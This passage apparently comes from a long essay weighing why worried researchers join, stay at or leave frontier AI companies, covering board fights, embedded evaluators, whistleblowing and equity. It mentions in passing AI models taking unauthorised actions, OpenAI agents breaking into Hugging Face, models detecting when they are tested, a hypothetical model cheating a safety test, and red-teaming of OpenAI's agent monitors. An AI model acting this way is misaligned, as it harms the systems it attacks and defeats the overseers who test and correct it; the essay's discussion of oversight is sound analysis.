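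The three asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with four outside groups, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than Altman promised. He made the promise before the firings, so the researchers' letter can't have caused it, but the letter may have made the promise harder to abandon.

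The committee is not known to have replied publicly to the letter, and there is no public evidence that it has halted a release since Christiano joined. After only three months, that is weak evidence about his influence. Committees do much of their work in private, and managers who expect an objection may postpone a launch before the committee raises one. But Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and so far the committee has few such results to its credit.

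### The dismissal of Sam Altman

An earlier OpenAI board tried to use its power in November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that after years of dealing with him they could no longer believe what he told them. The nonprofit board had full legal control of the company and its independent directors owned no shares in it, so on paper they were as well placed as anyone to put the mission ahead of profit.

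Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated Altman and then stepped down. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was back in charge less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

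Insiders clearly caused both the dismissal and its reversal, so people inside these companies can have influence. But the directors had only formal power, while the staff had the credible threat of leaving that Hirschman thought voice needs to be effective. The staff could leave without losing much, and the company could not run without them, though it could have replaced almost any one of them.

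An employee could have signed the letter and still cared about safety. The directors had explained themselves badly, and many employees thought they were saving OpenAI from collapse. Others may have signed because their colleagues had, or because they wanted a planned sale of employee shares to go ahead.

The directors who now have the power to halt a release face the same problem, because an order that most employees and investors oppose may not last. They might find more support today, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 call for tools to slow AI, according to Korbak and colleagues. But nobody knows how many of them would back a board that stopped their own company's launch.

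### The superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. People familiar with the team later told Fortune that the company had turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share.

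This failure is revealing because the promise should have been relatively easy to keep. Giving a safety team more computers barely slows everyone else's work, whereas delaying a product holds up the whole company, so insiders should find it easier to win resources than delays. Yet this team did not get what it needed, even though a co-founder led it and the company had made it a public promise.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI were left by August. He thought those who left had not coordinated, and that people were "individually giving up".

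The board crisis may explain part of this, since Sutskever had turned against Altman and lost. Goldman reports that Kokotajlo was already worried about the company's culture, but the removal of the safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal" for him. Something similar may have happened in July 2026, when, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI says the team remains. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts.

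One would expect people who joined a company for influence to leave when it stops listening. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he could keep working on the same problem, although his move also strengthened another company in the race. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed at OpenAI had found other teams that let them continue similar projects, so staying did not necessarily mean they had lost interest in safety. He thought he had probably made a positive difference there and did not regret joining, but he wished he had left sooner.

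OpenAI's safety researchers probably had their greatest influence through technical work. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and it also made them much easier to sell. Critics count it among the safety contributions that sped up the AI race, so even when a researcher clearly had influence, it can be uncertain whether they lowered the risk.

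### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

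If that is right, the delay is a costly signal that Amodei takes the danger seriously. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

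They expect more from a less noticeable promise, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. They estimate that if the company kept this up while AI took over more and more of the research, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. These estimates leave out whatever safety Anthropic gains by using the six weeks to improve security and alignment, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

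One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a set of models and would have turned to other work anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose the company if it were using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead.

It is harder to say whether employees who joined to influence the company contributed to the decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published six days before the announcement, reported such fears based on more than two dozen sources. Worried staff may well have pressed for a delay, but nobody has published an account of how Anthropic decided. The training was due to start in November, so the company may have decided before the article appeared.

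Outside events can produce the same result. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a Claude model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). A company can react to an accident like that without anyone having had special influence. Competition had also eased a little, since Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

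The November delay is better evidence because, on Amodei's account, no accident forced it. It suggests that who runs a frontier company matters. But Amodei is a founder and the chief executive, so his power to delay a training run is weak evidence of what a newly hired researcher could achieve.

### Whether companies change people more

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) that one worried employee can't change a company with 1,000 staff, duties to investors and rivals to beat. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. She had thought it reasonable to place safety researchers at OpenAI in 2016, when it was small and still forming its culture. She believes the chance to shape AI companies from inside disappeared around the time of ChatGPT, when they had a valuable product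 to race over.

A commenter called Jason added that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. Each act of influence has one person exerting it and one receiving it, so the totals must be equal. Some people can still exert far more influence than they receive. Amodei surely influences Anthropic's staff more than most of them influence him, but a new employee who meets hundreds of colleagues with settled opinions has little reason to expect the same.

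Kokotajlo described how this can happen without anyone lying. He told Goldman that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company, so he wasn't surprised that each company concludes that winning the race itself would be good for humanity. An employee who often has to defend her company to outsiders may also come to believe what she says, as people did in the essay experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe.

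However, several insiders, including Hubinger and Coxon, have kept opinions that their employers probably disliked. Owen Cotton-Barratt said in the discussion of Elmore's post that the corruption she described did not match his impression of the people he knew. He added that working at a company can give someone the expertise and standing to warn the public.

These examples don't show how common the problem is, because people whose views have drifted may not notice and have no reason to announce it. A good study would ask researchers what they believe when they receive an offer and again two years later, and do the same with people who turned similar offers down, but no such study seems to exist. If those who joined became less worried than those who refused, the company might have changed them, or they might have learned something reassuring from the inside.

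Elmore also complains that people who could warn the public stay silent because they work at an AI company, hope to work at one, or have friends there. She thinks this silence does the greatest harm. For people who join anyway, Jason suggested living on much less than their salary, keeping friends outside the company, and publishing the conditions under which they would quit. Publishing those conditions also gives them some influence, because the company then knows which decisions would make them leave.

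## Access to information, models and colleagues

Working at an AI company can give someone access to information, models, computing power and colleagues that outsiders can't get, without giving them influence. An engineer may be able to read every internal document about a new model and still have no say in when the company releases it. People can also have influence without access, as when a politician could ban the model but knows almost nothing about it.

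Insiders can use models months before the public does, including some that the company never releases. They have enough computing power for experiments that a university couldn't afford. They know what the company plans to build next, and they can question the people who built the last system. A safety researcher may want these things for her research, because the newest model may have faults that older ones lack. She may also want to judge for herself how close the danger is, or to be able to warn the public. Joe Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal from direct contact with the work at Anthropic. Access can attract investors too. Elon Musk has said he invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI.

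### What information is worth

Information improves a decision only if some possible finding would change it. Its value is the expected result of choosing after learning the finding, minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

Suppose that Nadia, a safety researcher at a university, has time for one of two projects. The first is a method for spotting misbehaviour in what models write while they reason. It would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 in a million if the companies' newest models still reason in readable language, and by nothing if they don't. The second is a method for studying the models' internal workings, which would lower the risk by 3 in a million either way. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the reasoning is readable, so she would choose the first project, with an expected benefit, in millionths, of

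80% × 5 + 20% × 0 = 4

If she joined a frontier company, she could look at the newest models before choosing. In four cases out of five she would find readable reasoning and do what she had planned to do anyway. In the fifth she would switch projects:

80% × 5 + 20% × 3 = 4.6

On these invented figures, the information is worth 0.6 in a million, all of it from the one case in five in which she switches. The job would be just worth taking for the information if her work for the company added 0.5 in a million to the risk, but not if it added 0.7. If somebody outside the companies had a two-in-three chance of publishing the answer, the information she gained by joining would be worth only 0.2 in a million.

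If Nadia would choose the first project whatever she saw, the information would be worth nothing to her. So anyone who says they joined a company to find out how dangerous AI is should be able to name a finding that would make them act differently.

### The case 80,000 Hours makes

80,000 Hours has presented access as a reason to join since at least 2023, when it published a career guide to the leading AI companies. The guide said that staff would learn a huge amount and meet impressive people, and that for someone early in their career this would probably matter more than the direct effect of their work. It said they could also complain, blow the whistle or resign if they saw something really harmful. It advised them to spend almost all their time doing their job well, because criticism from a high performer carries more weight.

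When 80,000 Hours updated the guide in 2024, it had become more worried about the companies, but it described the benefits of access in more detail. It said that safety researchers at the companies might have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators, and that people who work closely with AI systems find it easier to understand the systems' weaknesses.

Neither version treats access as a good enough reason to take just any job. The 2023 guide warned against work that makes training very large models more efficient, such as Omar's, unless the person feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good. The update added that governments and independent evaluators might later hesitate to hire someone who had worked at a frontier company, especially if they still owned shares in it.

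Critics also doubt that people need to join these companies to learn machine learning. They argue that anyone who can get hired by a frontier company could probably already do valuable research elsewhere. That is a fair objection to joining for the training, but it doesn't apply to researchers whose work depends on access to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### Warning from inside

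A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, questioned the idea of joining a company to be able to raise the alarm. The critic agreed that somebody should be in a position to do so but doubted that a new employee could do it well.

A new employee may never see the most sensitive information. Companies know that staff might leak, so they can be expected to keep such information for senior people and to tighten restrictions as the stakes rise. Some current employees say privately that they would blow the whistle, and a newcomer is unlikely to see anything they don't. Restrictions can also apply to a company's own researchers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI said that it had locked its researchers out of the model mainly responsible.

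An employee can also give this kind of warning only once. Even if the law stops the company from firing her, her managers can move her away from sensitive work, so she has to decide when to give it. Suppose a warning now has a 10% chance of persuading governments to act, and stronger evidence next year would raise this to 40%. She should wait only if there is more than a 25% chance that a warning next year would still come in time. She can't know that, and she may lose her access in the meantime.

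She also needs evidence clear enough to convince people who don't already agree with her. There may be no single moment at which a company's work becomes obviously dangerous. People who fear AI think there is already plenty of evidence, but it has not persuaded most governments to stop anything. An employee who waits for indisputable proof may never get it.

These objections are strong against a plan to reveal one decisive secret, but weaker against warnings that contain no secrets. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs after publicly backing Jacob Coxon's criticisms, and they could speak out again. But they gave opinions rather than internal documents or test results, so sceptics had nothing to check.

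### What outsiders can see

If Ruth says she stays at her company for the access, it matters how much of it she could get elsewhere. Open-weight models cover part of what she needs, because a researcher who just wants a capable model to study and retrain doesn't have to join a company. But studying open models won't show her what OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased systems can do. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before release, though they have depended largely on the companies' cooperation.

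METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. An employee normally sees only one company's internal models, so in this respect METR's staff had better access than most insiders.

That summer OpenAI let two outsiders study the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, describe three weeks in which they could read the company's internal code and documentation, including the monitoring models' instructions. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The exercise covered the system as of 21 July and left out changes that OpenAI was already making.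 Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had more limited access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and looked mostly at one week of the agents' activity. They could not query the model that had done most of the damage, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

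Anthropic has allowed longer visits. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. In October the company announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and desks.

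OpenAI's pilot with four outside groups offers less access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and a selection of OpenAI's tests and records. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much to reach a conclusion.

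A company can also withdraw the access it has granted. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and that it is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees use the building it works from. This is a serious objection to relying on METR as a regulator, but it matters less to a researcher deciding where to work, because a company can take away an employee's access just as easily by moving or firing her.

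A good outside job now gives people who research how models behave much of the access an insider has, though often with delays and for only weeks at a time. Outsiders see less of each company, but seeing several may make up for this when they judge the danger. Very few people can get such a job, though. The teams that METR and Apollo have placed inside the two companies have six members each, so most people who want to study unreleased models still have to join the company that makes them.

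### What secrecy does to the public value of access

An insider can use what she learns to guide her own work, but it helps the public only if she can share it, and employees normally promise to keep such information secret. Until 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. It ended the practice after a public outcry.

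*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for secrecy. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators are supposed to solve this problem by seeing the evidence and publishing their conclusions. Anthropic thinks they should own no shares in the company they are evaluating.

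The limits of this became clear in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. A company would have good reason to do that whether it feared a race or wanted to win one, so the redactions don't show which motive Anthropic had.

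The public still learned something from METR that it would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a confidential version, which was less certain: it put the central estimate slightly under two and called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from that summer's models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Many employees may have known as much or more, but METR had negotiated the right to publish.

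OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that matter most if Paul Christiano is right to fear the automation of AI research. Transluce's full report will go to the safety committee on which Christiano sits. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

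Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR. But if his former colleagues believe him, they may stop telling evaluators which documents to ask for.

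### Whether people choose jobs for access

Access is a much better explanation of why some people work at these companies than of why others do. Ruth uses it every day, because she can't test an unreleased model without it. Omar can make the next model's training faster without knowing how dangerous the model is, and lawyers and salespeople don't need to know that for their work either. Most jobs at a frontier company are like theirs, so a wish to study the danger can be the main motive for only a minority of the staff.

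Some safety researchers have acted as people seeking such access would. Jan Leike left OpenAI after it refused his team much of the computing power the team had requested, and joined another frontier company rather than a university. But he had also lost influence at OpenAI, so his move is also consistent with wanting more influence.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of the four groups in OpenAI's pilot. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, believing it could be more valuable in other ways. It then agreed to send its researchers into OpenAI. If the report is right, Goodfire's leaders wanted access, but not enough to give up their independence. Its owners may also have declined because they expected the fast-growing company to be worth more later.

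More people may soon face a similar choice. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should pay for more jobs outside the companies. If an Anthropic employee says she works there for the access but turns down a place on METR's team in the same building, her refusal will be evidence of another motive, provided the team has the access she needs.

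For now, the best evidence of whether people took a job for the access is how they use it. If Nadia joined a company to find out whether the newest models' reasoning was readable, she would probably check within a few weeks and change projects if it wasn't. If she still hadn't looked after two years, she probably took the job for some other reason.

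## Option value: staying in order to act later

An insider with little influence today may stay because she expects her presence to matter later. For example, she might be the only person in a meeting who knows that a model cheated on a safety test. Economists use the term option value for the worth of being able to act later, once more is known. The term comes from finance, where an investor can pay for the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price in the future. For an employee who stays, the equivalent of that payment is whatever harm her work does while she waits.

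Staying has option value only under three conditions:

1. She will learn something that could change what she ought to do.
2. She will still be able and willing to act on it.
3. Waiting costs less than the chance to act is worth.

Ruth uses present influence when she talks her manager into another month of tests. Her option to act later could be valuable even if she changed nothing for five years. An option is harder to tell from delay, because in both cases an employee with doubts keeps coming to work, but someone with an option can name what she is waiting for. An employee who plans to see how she feels next year is delaying, while one who plans to decide when the company says whether its models may do research unsupervised has an option, provided she could do something about the answer.

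Some people stay at a frontier company for a few years to qualify for a government post. That plan fits badly with a belief that the danger is close. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon said colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Someone who agrees with them has a reason to be at the company now, but little reason to spend those years preparing for a later job.

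### When staying pays

Suppose Ruth has come to think that her tests do slightly more harm than good, so that another year at the company does one unit of harm. There is a 10% chance that during the year a moment will come when an insider could prevent 30 units, perhaps by showing regulators that a model is deceiving its testers. (These figures are invented.) If p is the chance that Ruth would act when the moment came, staying is worthwhile only if

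10% × 30 × p > 1

which means that p has to be more than one in three.

That threshold is harder to meet than it sounds, because several things have to go right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Ruth still has a job close enough to the problem, a 70% chance that she recognises when to act, and a 60% chance that she is then willing to risk her career. Her overall chance of acting is about 34%, which is just enough to justify staying. If the chance that she is willing drops to 50%, her overall chance falls to 28% and she should leave.

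### Why the chance of acting falls

Shares are one reason employees can become less willing to leave or speak out. Companies usually hand shares over in stages, a process called vesting, so an employee who plans to leave after the next batch will face the same temptation to stay when the following one is due. Shares can also restrain people who have already left. Fortune (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who was "stressing" about vested shares he could not yet sell, which made up a huge part of his net worth. Ho was not talking about whistleblowing, but anyone in his position who wanted to expose OpenAI would be risking much of their wealth.

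Friendships have a similar effect, since a public accusation may hurt colleagues Ruth likes. Her views may also change. If she has learned something reassuring, it doesn't matter that she is less likely to act, because there is less danger to act against. But if she has merely absorbed her colleagues' opinions, she may not recognize when it is time to act.

Suppose her chance of acting is 50% in the first year and falls by eight percentage points a year. The expected benefit of staying is then 1.5 units in the first year, 1.26 in the second, 1.02 in the third and 0.78 in the fourth. Staying does one unit of harm each year, so she should leave after three years. But whatever made her less willing to act will probably also make her less willing to redo the calculation.

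A company may also fire an employee while she is waiting for the right moment to object. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Ruth is probably not the only one waiting, either. Suppose ten colleagues have seen the same evidence, and each has a 34% chance of acting, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten stay silent is

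0.66¹⁰ ≈ 1.6%

so it would hardly ever be up to Ruth. In practice the colleagues' decisions are linked, because a threat that silences one of them may silence them all, and several witnesses are more convincing than one. Her presence is therefore worth more than this figure suggests, but less than if she alone knew.

### Leaving is an option too

A former employee can also act when the moment comes. Suppose that Ruth's word would be worth only 12 units if she had left, because her knowledge would be out of date, but that she would be 80% likely to speak. Leaving then has an expected benefit of 0.96 units and does no harm:

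10% × 80% × 12 = 0.96

To do better by staying, she must be about 65% likely to act, rather than one in three.

The usual argument for staying is that an employee can resign tomorrow but may never get back in, so someone who is unsure has reason to stay. Some people do get back in. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and joined its foundation's board in 2026. Jasmine Wang, one of the fired researchers, had been an intern there in 2019 and returned from the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. Both had skills that OpenAI badly wanted, and an ordinary engineer who left with a public accusation could not count on being taken back.

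Staying isn't fully reversible either, because resigning wouldn't undo Ruth's year of work. If that work helped the company build a more dangerous model sooner, the model will still exist after she leaves.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X late on 8 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other researchers to think twice about what they were doing. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios.

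Coxon thought that many people stayed at OpenAI because they had not grasped what was at stake, and that people stayed at Anthropic because they believed nobody else would build superintelligence responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. CTech quotes him as saying that trying to solve alignment in a hurry "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

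He said that before he left Anthropic he had not seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners or skip oversight steps. Models were also becoming harder to monitor because they often detected when they were being tested.

An employee who highly valued the option to act later might have waited until corners were cut. Coxon seems to have thought the time to act had already come. He wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down, and asked his colleagues whether they would keep their heads down "or take this moment to call for different conditions". He thought preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

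He left Anthropic after four months and got no shares, because employees receive their first shares after six. Nolan reports that the company was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was not acting for money, though it would be better evidence if he had depended on the shares he gave up. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to give up the others. His OpenAI shares also gave him a financial stake in the effect of his warning. They would probably lose value if the warning led governments to slow AI down, but people who think such warnings are marketing could argue that it would raise their value. A loss seems more likely, since he accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's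 lives.

Nobody can say yet how much Coxon's resignation achieved. It prompted Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks to back him publicly, and four days later Sam Altman promised outside evaluators better access to OpenAI. But OpenAI was already under pressure over the break-in, and its chief scientist had called for a slowdown the day before Coxon resigned. The public may also learn very little from a resignation. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, warned in his resignation letter of a world "in peril", but Landymore calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Doom and Gloom*.

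Coxon's account is also evidence about how common this motive is, since neither of his explanations for why people stay involves waiting for a chance to act. Jasmine Sun did not report that motive from her conversations with researchers either.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and quit in 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" as it approached human-level AI. The contract that OpenAI gave departing staff at the time included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which banned them from criticising the company. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested shares, and OpenAI could bar former employees from the sales where they could cash in their shares.

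Kokotajlo refused to sign. He later estimated that the shares made up at least about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was willing to give up most of his family's wealth for that option, and he had to leave to get it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, but he used the option that August, when he told Goldman how many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left.

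Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end. Futurism reported that he had to surrender the shares, but after the journalist Kelsey Piper described the contract in Vox, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is still equally strong evidence of his motive, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

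*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from 2024, estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. One person OpenAI released partly explained why so few had spoken. He had noticed that he was still forbidden to mention the agreement, so he wrote to the company for permission to say that it no longer applied to him.

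An outsider who saw hundreds of former employees and few complaints might have concluded that they had nothing to complain about. But an employee who expects to speak freely after she leaves may have to choose between that freedom and her savings. If so, she may end up with neither her position inside the company nor the freedom to speak.

The contracts were probably not the main reason people stayed quiet, though. A former OpenAI employee who had gone on to work at METR commented on the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They blamed ordinary confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the companies' informal power, such as the ability to make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. All of these remained after OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism.

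Christiano signed the standard agreement when he left. He did not say so publicly until September 2026, when readers of the statement about his new board seat asked him. In between, he was head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he took that job, and that he disagreed with the legal and practical analysis in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One reader, who had worried that his silence made him less likely to blow the whistle in future, found his explanation reasonable.

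The worry was fair, because a board member's option to act later is worth little if he won't speak up when he needs to. But signing in 2021 is weak evidence of what Christiano would do now, because most departing employees seem to have signed, and he has since published an alarming estimate of the danger while sitting on OpenAI's board.

### Exit conditions

Ruth can protect her option by deciding in advance what would make her leave. She gives up some of the flexibility she is staying to keep, but leaving is the choice she is most likely to lose, and a rule she wrote before she had shares and friends at the company is harder to argue away.

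Some published conditions for staying are specific enough to check, such as the freedom to write that Carlsmith asked for. He has since argued publicly for delay, so Anthropic does not appear to have broken that condition, and his staying doesn't count against him.

Christiano's position is harder to assess because he named no decision by OpenAI and no level of risk that would make him resign. By November, when he was still on the board, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026), compared with the 4% he had given in September for a loss of control. He said of the AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

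If Christiano had promised in September to leave once his risk estimate passed 8%, he would now have to go. That would have been a bad promise, because someone who joined a board to stop a dangerous system is more useful when the danger is greater. A condition based on risk alone works better for an engineer like Omar, whose job is to make training faster. A good condition for Christiano would depend on what OpenAI does, such as releasing a system that its safety committee had voted to halt.

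Companies also set conditions for themselves, for example by promising to stop development at a certain level of ability until they have the right safeguards. Employees could adopt these conditions as their own. The former employee at METR liked a proposal, which they credited to Christiano, for companies to mark certain public statements as open to anonymous public corrections by staff. If a company broke its promise, Ruth could then say so without first giving up her job, which would make her more likely to act.

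### Who is left when the worried leave

Some people who fear AI argue against leaving an AI company because it would then be run by people who fear AI less. They call this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. Suppose five members of a ten-person team put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other five at 10%, for an average of 20%. If three of the more worried members resign, the average among the rest drops to about 16% without anyone changing their mind.

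OpenAI is the obvious test case because so many of its safety researchers left in 2024. Goldman's figures document the departures but don't measure their effect. If the argument were right, the company's later leaders should have been noticeably less worried about AI. Yet Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, warned in September 2026 that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months earlier.

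OpenAI might have been even more careful if the others had stayed, but nobody can observe that. Worry within a company can also grow, for example when its models break into other companies' systems and frighten people who were calm before. Researchers who leave may take their concerns to a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. And Coxon's departure made two of his worried colleagues more outspoken, at least for a while.

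The argument is strongest for people whose worry changes what they do at work. If a cautious member of a safety committee resigns and a complacent one takes the seat, the committee may approve a launch it would otherwise have stopped. The argument is much weaker for someone in Coxon's old job, because a pretraining researcher who privately fears superintelligence may train the same model as one who doesn't. It also seems stronger the more reckless a company becomes, since leaving would mean abandoning the company to reckless people, so an employee who relied on this argument alone would never have a reason to leave.

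## Pay and equity

Money can also keep a worried person at a frontier company. An engineer may simply want the income, or she may want money to give away. She may fear being poor once AI does most of the work, and want shares as protection. Or she may have joined for some other reason and now be unwilling to lose shares the company has already granted her.

These motives lead to different behaviour once an employee is rich. Someone who wants income should keep following the best offer. Someone afraid of poverty can leave as soon as she has enough to feel safe. Someone who wants to donate her pay should do so, and soon if she thinks the danger is only a few years away. Someone who stays only because she hates losing unvested shares might refuse the same job if it were offered to her today, and she should leave once the last of them vest.

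### What the jobs pay

Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is nearly $1.3 million a year. It is an average cost to the company, so a typical employee may get much less.

Employees' shares are worth far more than a year's pay. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). Early hires own a large part of this. Fore cites a count of at least 400 people with $100 million or more, while Firoz, in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, gives 600. If the $232 billion includes the seven founders, whose shares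 were worth about $140 billion, the average for everyone else is about $17 million.

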